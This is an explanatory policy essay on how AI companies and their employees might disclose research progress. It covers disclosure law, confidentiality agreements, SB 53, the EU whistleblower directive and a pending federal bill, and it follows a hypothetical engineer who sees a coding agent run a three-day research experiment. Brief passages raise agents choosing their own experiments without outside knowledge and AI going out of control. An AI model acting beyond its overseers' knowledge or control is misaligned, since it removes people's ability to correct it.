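American companies could also challenge a disclosure law under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court thought these reports would force companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A count of hours and interventions is much closer to the plain facts that courts usually let governments make companies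 disclose. It would be easier to challenge a law that made the coding-agent company say when it expected superintelligence. Legislators therefore have a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to require measurements of research progress and leave most forecasts voluntary.

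## What can a researcher inside a company disclose?

A company can report only what its executives know, and the engineer on the coding-agent team knows about the three-day experiment before they do. She can tell her manager, but her contract probably forbids her to tell anyone outside the company. Executives, who have commercial reasons to keep the experiment secret, then decide whether to make it public.

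### What employment agreements restrict

A *confidentiality agreement* forbids employees to reveal information that the company has not made public. It usually does not distinguish between trajectory and method, so the engineer could break hers by mentioning the three days or by publishing the training procedure. A *non-disparagement agreement* forbids employees to criticize the company, even if they rely entirely on public facts.

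OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign both confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, risking the loss of nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In May 2024 it promised not to cancel anyone's vested shares and dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It also released most former employees from the clause, which left them free to criticise the company but still bound to keep its information confidential.

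In an open letter of 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all stayed anonymous.

The letter asks companies to stop punishing criticism about risks and to set up an anonymous way for employees to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Under its proposals, employees could also raise concerns publicly if they protected trade secrets. They could publish confidential information about risks only if no adequate anonymous process existed or the process had failed.

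Under these principles, the engineer could say publicly that automated AI research was arriving faster than people realised. To publish the three-day figure, she would first have to try the anonymous process, if the company had one. This order is reasonable because a board or regulator might persuade the company to announce the figure itself. But the principles are voluntary, and a company could call the figure a trade secret.

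A promise not to retaliate is also hard to enforce, because a company can usually give another reason for dismissing someone. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part in the firing. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and other employees may decide not to risk speaking up.

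### What whistleblower laws protect

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report conduct they reasonably believe is illegal (Smith, 2026). Letting an agent run AI experiments breaks no law, so the whistleblower law would not protect an engineer who reported it.

SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, also protects some reports of lawful conduct. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two levels of protection. Any employee can safely report a violation of SB 53. But only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, can safely report a catastrophic risk when the company has broken no rule. Both levels apply only to people with employment contracts under California law, which could leave out much of a developer's staff in London or Zurich.

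Under SB 53, a covered employee may report company activity that she reasonably believes creates a specific and serious threat to the public, of the catastrophic kind the law defines. According to the text published by FindLaw, she may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The list does not include journalists or the public. The company may not punish her for these reports or use a contract to prevent them. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, according to the California Legislature's summary of the law.

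The engineer is probably not a covered employee, because she builds coding tools. A colleague on the safety team probably is covered, but he would struggle to show that one successful experiment created a specific threat of catastrophe.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group the law protects. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the resulting definition "unprecedented". The person who first sees an agent do something new is often a researcher trying to improve it, though legislators may have thought safety staff were best placed to judge a catastrophic risk. Protecting that researcher would create little danger of leaks, because she could tell only officials and managers.

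In the European Union, a 2019 directive on whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects current and former employees, contractors and job applicants, and they may report directly to the authorities. They may also go public if the authorities fail to act, usually within three months, or if they reasonably believe that a breach threatens the public with imminent or obvious danger. This is the only rule considered here that expressly allows disclosure to the public. The directive also treats technically lawful conduct as a breach if it defeats the purpose of EU rules. But the AI Act largely exempts research on models before they reach the market, so the engineer would still struggle to identify a breach by her company.

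The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still a bill. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with bipartisan support in May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it first.

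The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect a company's current and former staff, whatever their job. They could report a security weakness that might let someone steal AI technology, a violation of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Legisletter's *S. 1792* says that they could go to Congress, the Justice Department or their employer, and that if the company retaliated they could win back their jobs and twice their lost pay. Senator Grassley also wants to counter secrecy agreements. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says that companies' alleged use of restrictive agreements discourages staff from blowing the whistle.

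Access to Congress would matter most to the engineer, since legislators could ask her company about the experiment in a public hearing. But she would have to argue that the company had mishandled a specific danger, which would be difficult if it had noted the result and planned further tests.

| Rule | Whom it protects | What they can report | Who may receive it | A lawful research direction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
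| California's general law | Almost all employees in the state | Conduct they reasonably believe is illegal | Authorities, or managers and colleagues able to act | No |
| SB 53 | All employees for violations; safety staff for catastrophic risks | Violations of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger | For safety staff: attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues able to investigate | Only for safety staff, and only if it poses such a danger |
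| EU directive | Current and former staff, contractors, applicants | Breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | Employer, authorities, sometimes the public | Generally not |
| Federal bill (pending) | Current and former staff, contractors | Security weaknesses, violations, failure to respond to a specific danger | Congress, Justice Department, employer | Only if the company mishandles a specific danger |

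All four protect people who report violations more securely than people who report a worrying but lawful direction of research. Requiring companies to publish their progress would therefore help the engineer too. If SB 53 required a company to report its agents' longest research task, leaving out the three-day task in her case would be a violation, and any employee could safely report it. SB 53 already requires a large developer to follow its published safety framework, so if the company had promised there to assess its agents' research ability and had not done so, the engineer could report that.

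### What employees said in 2026

Employees could express concern by signing the *Pacing the Frontier* statement at little risk to themselves, because a company could hardly punish a junior researcher for signing the same statement as her boss. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, the signatories included Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist. The signatories said that society might need the option to buy time, and that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. They did not say how close any company was to automating its research.

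Some employees take positions as private individuals, as a Google DeepMind engineer did when he endorsed the proposed ban on superintelligence. Doing so makes clear that the opinion is not their employer's, but it does not free them to reveal what they have seen at work.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and left the industry. He had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes him saying that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight.

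The researcher who left Anthropic was issuing a general warning, not reporting misconduct. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, calls him a whistleblower but reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He was worried that the pressure to race would eventually make companies do so. He predicted to the Wall Street Journal that AI could already be out of control by the end of 2027, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

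Coxon's warning about a research trajectory included no measurements that an outsider could check. Nine days later, Anthropic published its automation index, which gave legislators more information about the company's progress. If Coxon had published internal figures, legislators could have compared his forecast with them, but he might have faced a lawsuit, and rivals would also have seen the figures.

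However, Coxon did reveal what company leaders say in private, which no official figure could. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes him as saying that executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press, "but I hear the same people express fear privately". If that is true, the companies' public statements give a false impression of what their leaders believe, which is a failure of candour. Coxon could say this without revealing any technical information.

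Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with the researcher who quit, but stayed in his own job. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes posts in which Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to find one. The probability is a personal guess, but the lack of a plan is a fact about the company's research that he was well placed to know. An employee can therefore sometimes disclose quite a lot without revealing a method.

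Politicians responded quickly. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* describes a broader reaction, including from some Republicans, than earlier warnings from AI company staff had received. But several of the proposals they discussed predated the warning, such as a bill requiring security audits that House members had introduced in July. Coxon probably brought these proposals more attention, though legislators still had little new evidence to use in drafting them.

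### Who should bear the duty?

The best reason to place the duty on individuals is that they know about the results. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation makes this point in support of the federal bill in a statement published by the Office of Senator Coons (2025). A company learns of a result only because someone reports it, and if each employee leaves the reporting to somebody else, the result may go unreported. In He Jiankui's case, dozens of confidants failed to warn the public in time.

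An engineer who has seen one experiment may not know that another team tried to repeat it and failed, or that a third team's agent has already worked for a week. Her company can check the result, combine it with others and correct it later. A fine would also hurt the company much less than losing her job would hurt her.

When employees each decide for themselves what to disclose, the person most willing to disclose also decides for everyone else. Suppose 100 employees know a training method that ought to stay secret, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*. It is a strong reason for employees not to publish methods on their own initiative, but a weaker reason to withhold a figure like the engineer's, which would do far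 less harm if she turned out to be wrong.

A company may withhold research because it fears helping rivals, alarming legislators or inviting limits on its work. The executives who decide what to announce may also own shares whose value depends on the decision. If only the company had a duty to disclose, the public would have to rely on the people with the most to gain from silence.

The company should therefore be responsible for telling the public, and the engineer for telling the company promptly and accurately what she saw. She should also refuse to help it mislead people, for instance by drafting an answer to a legislator that describes the agent as only a coding tool. If the company hides a result that the public has a fair claim to know, she may be justified in telling an authority or, if that fails, the public. It is harder to say that she *must* do so when she could lose her career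 for it, but that risk would not excuse silence if the danger were grave enough.

### Pressing internally or leaving

An employee who cannot disclose what she knows can still try to change what the company does. Coxon urged researchers at AI companies to "call for different conditions". The engineer could ask her managers to include the three-day result in their next public report, and get colleagues to sign the request, because the company would find it harder to ignore half the team than one engineer. She could also refuse to help turn the agent into a research tool until her managers agreed.

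A researcher who stays at the company can also see what happens next, and Hubinger's statement carried more weight because he was still leading the work he described. But she could use the same reasoning to justify staying whatever the company did. According to Stanciuc, Coxon said that researchers see the hazards clearly but continue because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. She could guard against this by deciding in advance what would make her leave, such as the company letting agents choose their own experiments without telling anyone outside.

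Leaving ends her contribution to the work, though the company may soon replace her. It can also be expensive. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares, although he kept shares in OpenAI. A former employee has more time and freedom to argue for better rules, as Kokotajlo did when he helped write a proposal that developers announce major capabilities before releasing them. But she will no longer see new results, and her confidentiality agreement will probably still cover those she saw before leaving. If she leaves without explaining why, the public will learn nothing about the coding agent.
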